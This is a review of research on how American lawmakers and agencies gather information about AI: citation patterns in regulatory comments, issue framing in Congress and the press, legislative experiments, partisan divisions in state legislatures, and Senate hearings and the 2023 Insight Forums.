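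Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, checked whether the comments show this pattern. They searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "large language model" and "frontier model", and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, they discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They then removed copies from mass campaigns and files with no readable text, which left 2,664 comments. They describe 40 dockets throughout the paper, but one of their regressions on all 2,664 comments lists only 26, and they do not explain the difference.

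They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. To test it, they hand-marked 4,813 pieces of citation text in 101 documents. Gemini found between 81 and 90 percent of them, depending on the kind, and about 80 percent of what it returned was correct. These errors would distort a comparison between groups only if they were more common in one group than another. Accuracy was nearly the same for links and footnotes, so differences in citation style are unlikely to have caused the results.

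The researchers then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and sorted the commenters into six types. Longer comments naturally cite more, so the comparison has to allow for length. They used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, as citations do when many comments have few and some have a great many. In simplified form, for a comment of *w* words with an expected number of citations *μ*:

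ln *μ* = *β*₀ + *β*(type) + 1.261 × (ln *w* − average of ln *w*) + organisation effect + docket effect

The organisation effect accounts for groups that comment repeatedly and always cite many or few sources. The docket effect accounts for agencies whose questions lead commenters to cite more. Business is the baseline, so exp(*β*) for another type of commenter is the ratio of citations in its comment to citations in a business comment of equal length.

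| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | Baseline |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university's had nearly ten. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 (2^1.261), so a business would have had to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

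Businesses also cited research articles 83 percent less often than websites, while universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses but did not differ reliably from them in citing research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms rely on informal sources and their associations argue from law. Industry's comments on a docket, taken together, are therefore better documented than the firms' comments alone, but the additional sources are mostly legal and governmental, not scientific.

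The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as a study of the food industry had found. About half of business comments contained at least one self-citation, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically reliable. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8 percent. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

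Tran and colleagues write at one point that business commenters refer to their own research most often, but their counts for research articles show the opposite. Universities' own work made up 40.3 percent of the research they cited, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1 percent of those citations were to preprints, papers released before peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Companies may have been citing weaker work, or simply newer work. Preprints made up 41.9 percent of all the research cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter once the model adjusted for length and organisation. Agencies were therefore receiving recent research from all types of commenter, which makes it harder to blame late official action on a lack of current evidence in the dockets.

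By this measure, companies' comments contain less technical information than other people's, which is good evidence against the claim that companies are overwhelming agencies with technical information through comments. It is weaker evidence against information capture in general, because a citation is only one kind of information. The things a frontier company knows best are how its unreleased models behave and what it costs to test them. It can describe these in a comment without citing anything, and outsiders can't easily check them. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports and other material attached to a main comment, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its information. But they found only 165 submissions with more than one attachment, and many of the extra files were duplicates.

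The counts don't fully justify the paper's labels for the commenters. The paper calls civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices before an official, because these groups cite many kinds of source. It calls businesses "issue advocates", who narrow those choices. But an advocacy group can cite fifty sources that all favour one policy, and the data do not record which policies a comment supported. The paper also raises the possibility that companies call for evidence-based policy as a delaying tactic, but the counts cannot show this. A company might cite few sources because its lawyers wrote the comment from experience.

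Dockets also leave out much of the contact between companies and officials. Executives meet agency heads in private, and companies pay lobbyists to do the same, so a firm with good access may put little effort into its written comment. A docket also opens only after an agency has chosen a subject, so the comments don't record cases where a company persuaded an agency not to take one up.

No one knows how much effect the comments had, either. Many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not produced a regulation, so there was no final text to compare with the requests. The research they review on other federal rules is mixed. Several studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love analysed 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they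 cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, particularly when they are rejecting requests from well-resourced groups.

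## How issue frames, the public and the press move lawmakers' attention

Lawmakers often hear about AI outside formal proceedings, from constituents, newspapers and advocacy groups. These sources usually present AI through an issue frame, which defines what kind of problem it is. An innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, an ethics frame as a risk to people's rights and fair treatment, and a competition frame as a contest with China. A safety frame presents it as a possible cause of disaster, for example if a developer lost control of a model.

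The way an AI capability is framed affects both the remedy lawmakers consider and the committees that handle it. For example, if a model that writes software is seen mainly as a source of growth, the obvious response is to fund research and train workers, which is work for the science and commerce committees. If the main concern is that it copies programmers' work, the issue is copyright, which belongs to the judiciary committees. If the concern is that China might build a better model, the armed services committees have an interest, and if it is that the model might hack power stations, the homeland security committees do too.

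Congress has examined language models in several of these ways. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023 a Judiciary subcommittee discussed licences and audits at a hearing subtitled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". In May 2025 the Commerce Committee held one called "Winning the AI Race". In April 2025 a House Science subcommittee examined DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model competed well with American ones. According to R Street Institute, the full committee's chairman described the subject as technological leadership, innovation and national security. BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), a lobbying firm's overview, describes how Brett Guthrie, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, treated AI partly as a matter of electricity and building permits.

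The change between the two Senate hearings had other causes besides framing. Republicans had taken control of the Senate in between, and the new Commerce chairman was Ted Cruz, who had talked about economic benefits and China at his AI hearing in 2016. A chairman can choose the frame that suits his committee, so the committee that takes up a subject may be as much a cause of its framing as a result. But party control alone doesn't explain which committee takes up a subject. In September 2025, under the same Republican majority, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths.

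### Twitter, the *New York Times* and Congress from 2017 to 2019

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether the public leads Congress's attention to AI and whether the framing of the issue makes a difference. He collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing "artificial intelligence", all from 2017 to 2019. Members of Congress posted about 1.1 million messages in those years, so about one in 750 concerned AI. Fewer than half of the members who used Twitter posted about AI at all.

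Schiff identified each frame with a dictionary of keywords. Ethics words included "bias", "privacy" and "rights", innovation words included "growth", "invest" and "startup", and competition words included "China", "military" and "arms race". A message needed only one keyword to count under a frame, and it could count under several. He checked the results by reading 1,000 messages from the public and 1,000 from Congress. The ethics dictionary found 87 percent of the ethics messages from Congress but only 70 percent of those from the public. There was no separate safety frame. "Safe" and "threat" were ethics words, so a warning about catastrophe would have been grouped with a complaint about biased hiring.

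Innovation was a common frame in Congress throughout, appearing in 20 to 50 percent of members' AI messages in a typical week. The ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half, overtaking innovation, and the competition frame rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the public, the ethics frame grew only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. The *Times* figures are less informative because a newspaper article is long enough that it probably contains a keyword from every list. By the end of the period, more than 90 percent of articles counted as ethics and more than 90 percent as innovation.

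Congress's turn to ethics therefore didn't follow a similar turn among the people Schiff sampled. But he searched for Congress's messages with a long list of terms, including "facial recognition", "deepfake" and "self-driving", while a public message had to contain #AI. House committees held hearings on face recognition and deepfakes in 2019, and members' messages about them probably account for part of the rise. The public sample leaves out anyone who complained that year about police scanning faces but didn't add the hashtag.

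Schiff used two methods to test whether one group's attention predicts another's. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) modelling compares two groups within the same week. In simplified form,

*C*(*t*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*P*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

where *C* is the number of congressional messages in week *t*, *P* is the number of public messages, and *ε* is the part that *P* doesn't explain. ARIMA deals with patterns over time in *ε*. For this pair of groups, the model used changes from week to week, since two counts that both grow over three years would otherwise look connected for that reason alone. It also allowed an unusual week to affect the next.

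When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation in the weekly count, members of Congress posted 1.49 more messages that week. That is an increase of 22.4 percent over the weekly average of 6.66 that Schiff reports. The table shows the results by frame. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

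| Increase in congressional messages with a one-standard-deviation rise in | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public messages | 22.4% (*p* = 0.003) | 20.2% (*p* = 0.015) | 13.1% (*p* = 0.149) | 3.7% (*p* = 0.733) |
| *New York Times* articles | 13.1% (*p* = 0.024) | 18.0% (*p* = 0.012) | 13.6% (*p* = 0.079) | 3.7% (*p* = 0.736) |

Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when the subject is innovation. This is plausible for competition, where the estimates are close to zero. The evidence is weaker for ethics, because the ethics estimate is more than half the size of the innovation estimate and the difference between them could be due to chance. The dictionary also missed 30 percent of the public's ethics messages, which would tend to hide a real link. The percentages also depend on a baseline of 6.66 messages a week, but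 1,477 messages over three years is about 9.4 a week. With that average, the headline increase would be about 16 percent.

The other method, vector autoregression, includes all three groups and looks at who moved first. It predicts each group's count from all the groups' counts in the previous two weeks. For Congress, showing only one of the two weeks,

*C*(*t*) = *a* + *b*₁*C*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *b*₃*N*(*t* − 1) + error

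where *N* is the number of *Times* articles. Earlier public messages explained 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and earlier articles explained 4 to 5 percent. Congress and the *Times* explained almost none of the variation in the public's attention. Again, the public's lead appeared for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

Neither method establishes cause, as Schiff says. If a company announces a new product on Monday, the public and members of Congress may both post about it by Friday without either influencing the other. He thinks such common causes are unlikely to explain much because the relationship is lopsided, with a one-standard-deviation rise in congressional messages accompanying only 2.4 percent more public ones. This argument doesn't work well for the same-week results, because those regressions measure much the same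 correlation in both directions, and their *p*-values are nearly identical (0.003 and 0.002). The percentages differ mainly because congressional messages, which average about seven a week, vary far more relative to their number than public ones, which average 31,000.

The lagged results are better evidence because they use the order of events, but members of Congress may react to the same news more slowly than other people. The two methods also give different results on timing. When Schiff reran the ARIMA models with public messages from one to three weeks earlier instead of the same week, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

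The data end almost three years before ChatGPT came out. People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were a small group with a special interest in the technology, and Schiff expects they were younger, more educated and more often male and urban than the population as a whole. His results can't show whether the much larger public that began using chatbots in 2023 has led Congress in the same way, or on the same frames.

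### Ethical language and economic remedies

Members of Congress can talk about ethics without proposing any rules. Schiff's study of 63 federal strategy documents, whose focusing events were mostly economic and geopolitical, also found that most of the solutions they proposed were familiar from older technology policy: more research funding, wider access to data, a larger skilled workforce and preparations for military uses. When the documents proposed measures on privacy, transparency or trust, they often justified them as a way to get more people to use AI. For example, a December 2020 executive order on the federal government's own use of AI linked public trust to the technology's continued adoption.

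This merging of frames matters in practice because if a transparency rule is meant to increase adoption, officials have little reason to keep it once people are using the product anyway. Schiff also found that agencies in particular sectors tended to interpret general ethical aims through their existing norms and tools. Almost all the documents called for public participation, but most of their specific recommendations were to consult experts from industry or government.

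Merged frames were much rarer on Twitter, where the great majority of messages used only one frame. The ethics frame's growth to half of Congress's messages therefore strongly suggests that members had noticed the harms, but it is only weak evidence that they were ready to require the technology's developers to address them.

### An experiment with 7,300 state legislative offices

Unlike a time series, an experiment can establish cause. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a preregistered experiment from late 2021, in which Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. They randomly assigned each office to receive one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group,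 basic background about the think tank. The frame was either competition, including economic competition, or ethics. The competition story described the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit after a face recognition error.

The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link to further material, registered for a webinar on AI for state legislators, or attended it that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. That difference was too small to show that either worked better. The ethics and competition frames also did equally well within each party.

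These percentages are relative to the control group. If 30 in every 1,000 control offices had responded, for example, a 34 percent increase would mean about 40. A click also takes little attention, and it may have come from an aide. Still, random assignment means that the emails caused the difference, whereas Schiff could not show a causal effect with Twitter messages.

Personal stories seem to attract legislators' attention on other subjects too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use. The emails went to state and federal lawmakers already active on the issue, whereas Schiff and Schiff wrote to almost every state legislator.

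In the AI experiment, legislators' offices that received plain expert information engaged about as much as those that received a story. A capability without victims can therefore get a legislator's attention if somebody sends a clear account of it. This weakens one possible explanation for Congress's choice of subjects, that lawmakers ignore a capability until they hear a story about someone it harmed. That explanation would fit the fact that driverless cars, face recognition and deepfakes all had named victims, while AI that writes code had none. The emails don't show whether the attention would last through months of work on a bill.

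Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that they lacked the information the emails offered. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the least-equipped legislatures, which probably needed the help most, were harder to reach.

### How AI became partisan in state legislatures

At the time of the experiment, the parties in most states had not yet taken sides on AI. To study how the parties began to divide, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado had passed since 2019. Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no reliable difference between the parties. Nearly three quarters of all the legislators,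 and 70 percent of the Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Legislators divided by party on some of the more specific questions. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats supported formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks exceeded the benefits. The parties barely differed on the risks of driverless cars (28 and 31 percent) or personalised recommendations (53 and 48 percent). Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that members' views depended on whether a use of AI involved an issue the parties already disputed.

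An Idaho law shows how changing the frame can avoid such a quarrel. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Another representative denied any such bias, and the state's criminal defence lawyers called the problem theoretical compared with the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney replied at the same hearing that the main concern was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, Chaney offered to work with others to refocus it on transparency. The amended bill, which dropped the requirement to prove an absence of bias and opened the software's documents to the public, passed unanimously.

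The bill's supporters included the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail and whose director helped draft the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so the industry was promoting regulation of AI because the technology threatened its income. The argument about secret software may have been sincere, but it also gave the coalition a more popular case than defending bail.

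Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre subsystem shopping, which means attaching an issue to whichever established policy field offers the best chance of success. Chaney's bill stayed in the House committee for judicial matters, but legislators came to see it as a bill about government use of opaque technology, partly because a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over software that Idaho had used for Medicaid decisions. A new frame can therefore win votes without moving a bill to another committee.

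Republican support for AI bills varied in Illinois and Colorado. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed to make employers tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later some Republicans voted against making certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity, although another Republican had argued for the measure. In Colorado a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, after insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A 2022 Colorado bill on face recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the face recognition company Clearview AI.

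The Colorado bills differed in so many ways that framing alone can't explain their outcomes. One regulated private insurers and the other mainly public bodies, and the insurers were better organised than Clearview. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so their cases exclude any bill that died because its frame divided the parties.

Another study, of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, also suggests that parties divide over particular kinds of AI policy. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues classified the bills by whether they mentioned protecting the public or equal opportunity. Democrats were more likely to support the bills that did, Parinandi told Grossmann (2025) in *Making AI policy*. Support for the other bills, many of which aimed to attract investment, followed no clear party pattern. More recently, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026)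 found in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* that Democratic-leaning states were leading on AI legislation.

### Frames since ChatGPT

Studies of frames since 2022 are narrower than Schiff's, and none follows the public, the press and Congress together. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news coverage before and after the chatbot's release and found that sentences describing AI as the speaker became much more common. The study used "frame" in the linguistic sense of the situation a word brings to mind, so it shows how journalists wrote about AI but not whether they presented it as an economic or an ethical problem.

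The parties in Congress have moved apart on AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published in June 2026, sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in either party took the opposite view. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, described AI as a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China, combining two of Schiff's frames.

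The reporter, Anusha Mathur, acknowledged that this sorting was subjective. When she told members how she had classified them, many Democrats' aides objected to the label "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved to "mixed". Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but in his reply to Mathur he praised the technology's "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. Min framed AI differently for different audiences, so a study that relied on only one of his statements could misclassify him.

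Heonuk Ha, a researcher Grossmann also interviewed, had found what looks like the opposite, that Democrats in Congress were more active and more positive in promoting AI. But Ha studied bills, and a member can sponsor funding for AI research while criticising the companies that sell AI. Any measure of whether a party is "for" AI has to separate support for the technology from opposition to regulating it.

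The safety frame seems to divide the parties less so far. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that members of both parties were proposing policies after several prominent cyber incidents, amid growing concern that developers could lose control of frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers oversight, incident reporting and transparency about model development. In experiments with the public, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did not find that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern for present harms, as some critics fear it does.

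Agreement that frontier models are dangerous hasn't settled who should regulate them. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article from a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, warned in August that the argument over preempting state laws could overshadow the bill's safety provisions.

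## Who is invited to testify

Lawmakers also pick up ways of framing an issue from the people they invite to testify. A committee that wants to learn about language models can hear from the companies that build them, the academics who study them or the workers whose jobs they affect, and each group will describe a different problem.

### Choosing witnesses and checking their interests

Committee staff look for possible witnesses, and members of the majority party suggest names to the chair. Ban and colleagues note that committees may invite any number of people, most of whom are eager to come, and can subpoena those who are not. The minority party has a right to a separate day for its own witnesses, but it usually settles for naming one person on the chair's panel.

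House rules require witnesses from outside government to file a CV and a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure form. On the form they list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject that they or the organisation they represent received in the past three years. Since 2021 they have also had to say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule of this kind.

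Neither chamber requires think tank witnesses to disclose their institutions' private American donors. A scholar whose institute takes money from an AI company can therefore support that company's position without mentioning the money, unless a member asks.

### When committees want experts

Ban and colleagues sorted the witnesses in their records from 1960 to 2018 into 18 types. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25 percent. Companies supplied 9 percent, universities and think tanks 8 percent, and labour unions 2 percent. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977–78, and Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did then.

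To compare what different witnesses contribute, the researchers counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Among witnesses, federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a federal official used about 32 more of these words than a private citizen. The measure is crude because a witness can use analytical words without giving a sound analysis.

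The researchers then asked whether a committee invites different people when it has a specific bill in front of it. In simplified form, their model for House hearings was:

share of witnesses of one type = *β* × (1 if the hearing considers a bill, otherwise 0) + committee effect + subject effect + Congress effect + other controls + error

Committees invited more witnesses in total when they had a bill, and relatively more from unions, trade associations and membership groups. They invited relatively more federal officials, researchers and companies when there was no bill. Ban and colleagues argue this is because a chair who has not yet taken a position wants to learn about the subject, while one with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it.

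On AI, companies therefore tend to testify while a committee is still deciding what the problem is, and organisations of people affected by the technology tend to testify once there is a draft to react to. Most AI hearings have been exploratory.

The mix of witnesses also varies with party control. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses was 2.6 percentage points lower, and researchers' share was 2 points higher, a rise of about a fifth. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union addresses. Committees seem to avoid giving the other party's administration a platform, even though its officials often know most about how a policy works.

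After the Office of Technology Assessment closed, research witnesses dropped by at least 24 percent in the House committees on Science and on Energy and Commerce, the two that had relied on it most. The comparison ends in 2000, so it can't show whether the loss still affected those committees when they took up AI.

In the draft paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye asks when committees choose academics over other witnesses. Academics write for one another, and busy staff find their work harder to use than a think tank's briefing. But academics' careers depend on original research rather than political demand, so Dye expects some of them to have studied a problem before Congress notices it. Think tanks and agencies need to show that policymakers use their work, so they should take up the problem later.

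Dye tested this on hearings from 1969 to 2021, counting researchers from universities with very high research activity. To measure how new a subject was, Dye compared the summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. One measure counts words that had never appeared before. Another uses software that turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions:

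novelty = 1 − (**v** · **m**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**m**‖)

Here **v** is the vector for the hearing and **m** is the average vector for hearings on the topic in the previous five Congresses. Novelty is close to zero if the hearing covers much the same material as those earlier hearings.

Academics made up a larger share of witnesses at more novel hearings. Each additional new word raised the odds that a witness was an academic by about 4 percent. Dye predicts an increase of roughly one percentage point per word for the House Science Committee, where academics are common. Academics appear at 21 percent of all hearings and make up 18 percent of the witnesses at those hearings, so their average share across all hearings is about 4 percent. From that baseline, one new word adds less than a fifth of a percentage point.

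Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern, so committees were not simply inviting more experts of every kind to novel hearings. However, hearings on technical research use unusual words and attract academics whether or not the subject is new to policy, and sorting hearings into 20 broad topics may not fully separate the effect of technical content from the effect of novelty.

Dye did not test companies, but they too invest in a technology before politicians ask about it, because they hope to sell it. They also have frontier models before academics do. A committee's best-informed witnesses on a new AI capability may therefore also be those with the most money at stake.

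### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". Three were about general rules for AI, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. The six hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony in total.

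Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 participants. Eight are labeled only "Tech Industry", three have a mixed label such as "Academia, Tech Industry", and two are former industry people. The industry's share was therefore between 38 percent (8 of 21) and 62 percent (13 of 21), depending on who is counted as industry. Ten of sixteen is close to the top of that range, but even that falls short of the paper's claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry.

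Three of the eight ran small companies that make synthetic voices or detect deepfakes. Only two, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, headed companies whose main business was frontier models.

The panels were still unusual for Congress. The table groups the 21 witnesses by their main affiliation at the time and compares them with Ban and colleagues' figures for all hearings.

| Witnesses | All hearings, 1960–2018 | "Oversight of AI", 2023–24 |
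|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25% | 0 |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 (5%) |
| Companies and trade associations | 15% | 12 (57%) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 (33%) |
| Labour unions | 2% | 0 |
| Others | 38% | 1 (5%) |

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many ordinary hearings exist to question officials about their agencies. But companies and their associations had more than three times their usual share of witnesses, and researchers had about four times theirs. Academics made up four of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings and three of the twelve at the rest. This also fits Dye's theory, although the change of subject could also explain it.

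Leach looked for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared. The method was thematic analysis, in which a researcher marks passages of text, groups them into themes and writes notes on what connects them. Most passages were about three lines long. Leach found three ideas that came up across the hearings:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, and added that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.
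- Nobody can stop AI's development. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal doubted that a pause in development would ever happen.
- American companies are defending national values against China. Rijul Gupta, who ran the detection company Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI that reinforced Communist Party values.

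The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not that the senators learned this from the executives, as Leach argues they did. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Coons also spoke in May 2023, before either Dally or Gupta had testified. Ted Cruz had raised both AI's benefits and China in 2016. The largest estimate of those benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

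Leach also doesn't count how often each idea appeared or was disputed. Leach started from Steven Lukes's theory that power can shape what people want, and looked for ideas that served the industry. A researcher looking for signs of alarm in the same 15 hours would also have found many, including Amodei's warning about biological attacks.

Some of the paper's conclusions depend on premises that the hearings could not test. Leach holds that AI models copy without learning or understanding, that the industry's promises are hype the technology will never live up to, and that talk of future benefits hides present harm. The second premise looks weaker now, given the growth in METR's time horizons. The third has some support, since no union or civil rights group testified. But two of the six hearings were about harm to journalism and elections, and witnesses at the first hearing supported licensing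 AI developers. A senator could also believe that nobody could stop AI and still want to regulate it.

### The closed forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The group held nine private AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, partly because AI did not fit neatly into any single committee's jurisdiction.

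After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, "doomsday scenarios", and national security. The working group said more than 150 experts attended. Its official lists have 174 entries for 169 people, because five attended twice.

Miller (2023) recorded the attendees of the Senate's AI Insight Forums in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* and interviewed many of them. Technology executives including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg dominated the first session, where about 60 percent of attendees were prominent industry figures. Later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 people at the first six sessions, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from universities.

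Thirteen of the first 127 attendees at Schumer's private forums represented unions, and five of those 13 attended the session on the workforce. Union representatives made up about 10 percent of the attendees, more than four times their share of witnesses at ordinary public hearings. After the second forum, a film director complained that only one of the 43 people invited so far was an artist.

The private format drew criticism from the start. Senators could not ask questions at the first forum, and Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". The forums left a partial record. For example, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists statements from 15 of the 17 participants in the doomsday session. But outsiders can't check who answered whom, or which arguments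 changed a senator's mind.

Of the 17 people in the doomsday session, two came from frontier developers (OpenAI and Anthropic), five from other companies or investors, five from universities, four from nonprofit organisations and one from a union federation. They disagreed sharply. Schumer asked each for the probability that general AI would end in disaster. According to Russell, almost all of those who said zero had a financial interest in AI. Others argued that dealing with current problems such as discrimination and disinformation would help prevent larger ones.

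Few senators heard this exchange. More than 65 attended the first forum, but only two besides the four hosts came to any part of the eighth.

Miller considered the national security session perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Two of its 21 participants came from civil liberties groups and one from a union. Most of the others had careers in technology companies, defence firms or the military. Schumer mentioned China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then first questioned Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Industry representatives asked the government to "make big bets on AI". Participants gave little time to whether the government should increase military AI spending at all.

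### From the forums to the Senate roadmap

In May 2024 the working group published a roadmap of subjects for committees to take up. Its chapters closely follow the topics of the last eight forums, and its recommendations for particular capabilities show what the senators kept from those discussions.

| Capability | At the forums | In the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | No session, and not among the main topics | A federal framework for testing and use, partly to compete with China |
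| Face recognition | A major topic in the session on high-impact uses | No mention |
| Deepfakes | Elections and copyright sessions | Laws on sexual images, and labels for election content |
| Hacking | National security session | Laws to strengthen American cyber capabilities |
| Biology | Doomsday session | Safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons |
| General-purpose models | Doomsday session, mostly about general AI | Define general AI, study its risks, and decide when to require tests before release |

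The roadmap did not mention face recognition, although four House Oversight hearings had been about it and Hoan Ton-That, the head of the face recognition company Clearview AI, had spoken at length in the fourth forum. A labour leader there objected that people had used the technology to monitor workers and identify protesters. The roadmap's general language on discrimination and constitutional rights could cover these uses, but it gave no committee a specific task on them.

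The roadmap's most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, a figure from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired. Everyone at the innovation forum had agreed on it, according to the working group. The senators only asked committees to work out when a requirement to test frontier models before release might be justified.

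The working group's aim of finding consensus probably explains much of this difference, since it is easier to agree on research money than on which products companies should be barred from releasing. Most of the major risks came up at the forums, so the roadmap's vagueness about rules does not mean that the senators were unaware of them.

### What developers know and what they leave out

*How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) points out that members of Congress vote on subjects from agriculture to national security without being experts in them. The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the developers. They know how a model behaved before its release, which safety tests they ran and what those tests cost. A committee that refused to hear them would have to rely on the developers' public statements. Developers also volunteer information that could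 hurt their industry, as Amodei did when he warned senators that AI could aid biological attacks.

Expertise in building a model doesn't include knowing how it affects people. Bonnie Castillo, who directs National Nurses United and attended the workforce forum, described hospitals that had tried for years to replace nurses' judgement with error-prone algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told the session on high-impact uses that some products, such as software that assesses job candidates on video, do not appear to work for anyone, a possibility their sellers are unlikely to raise.

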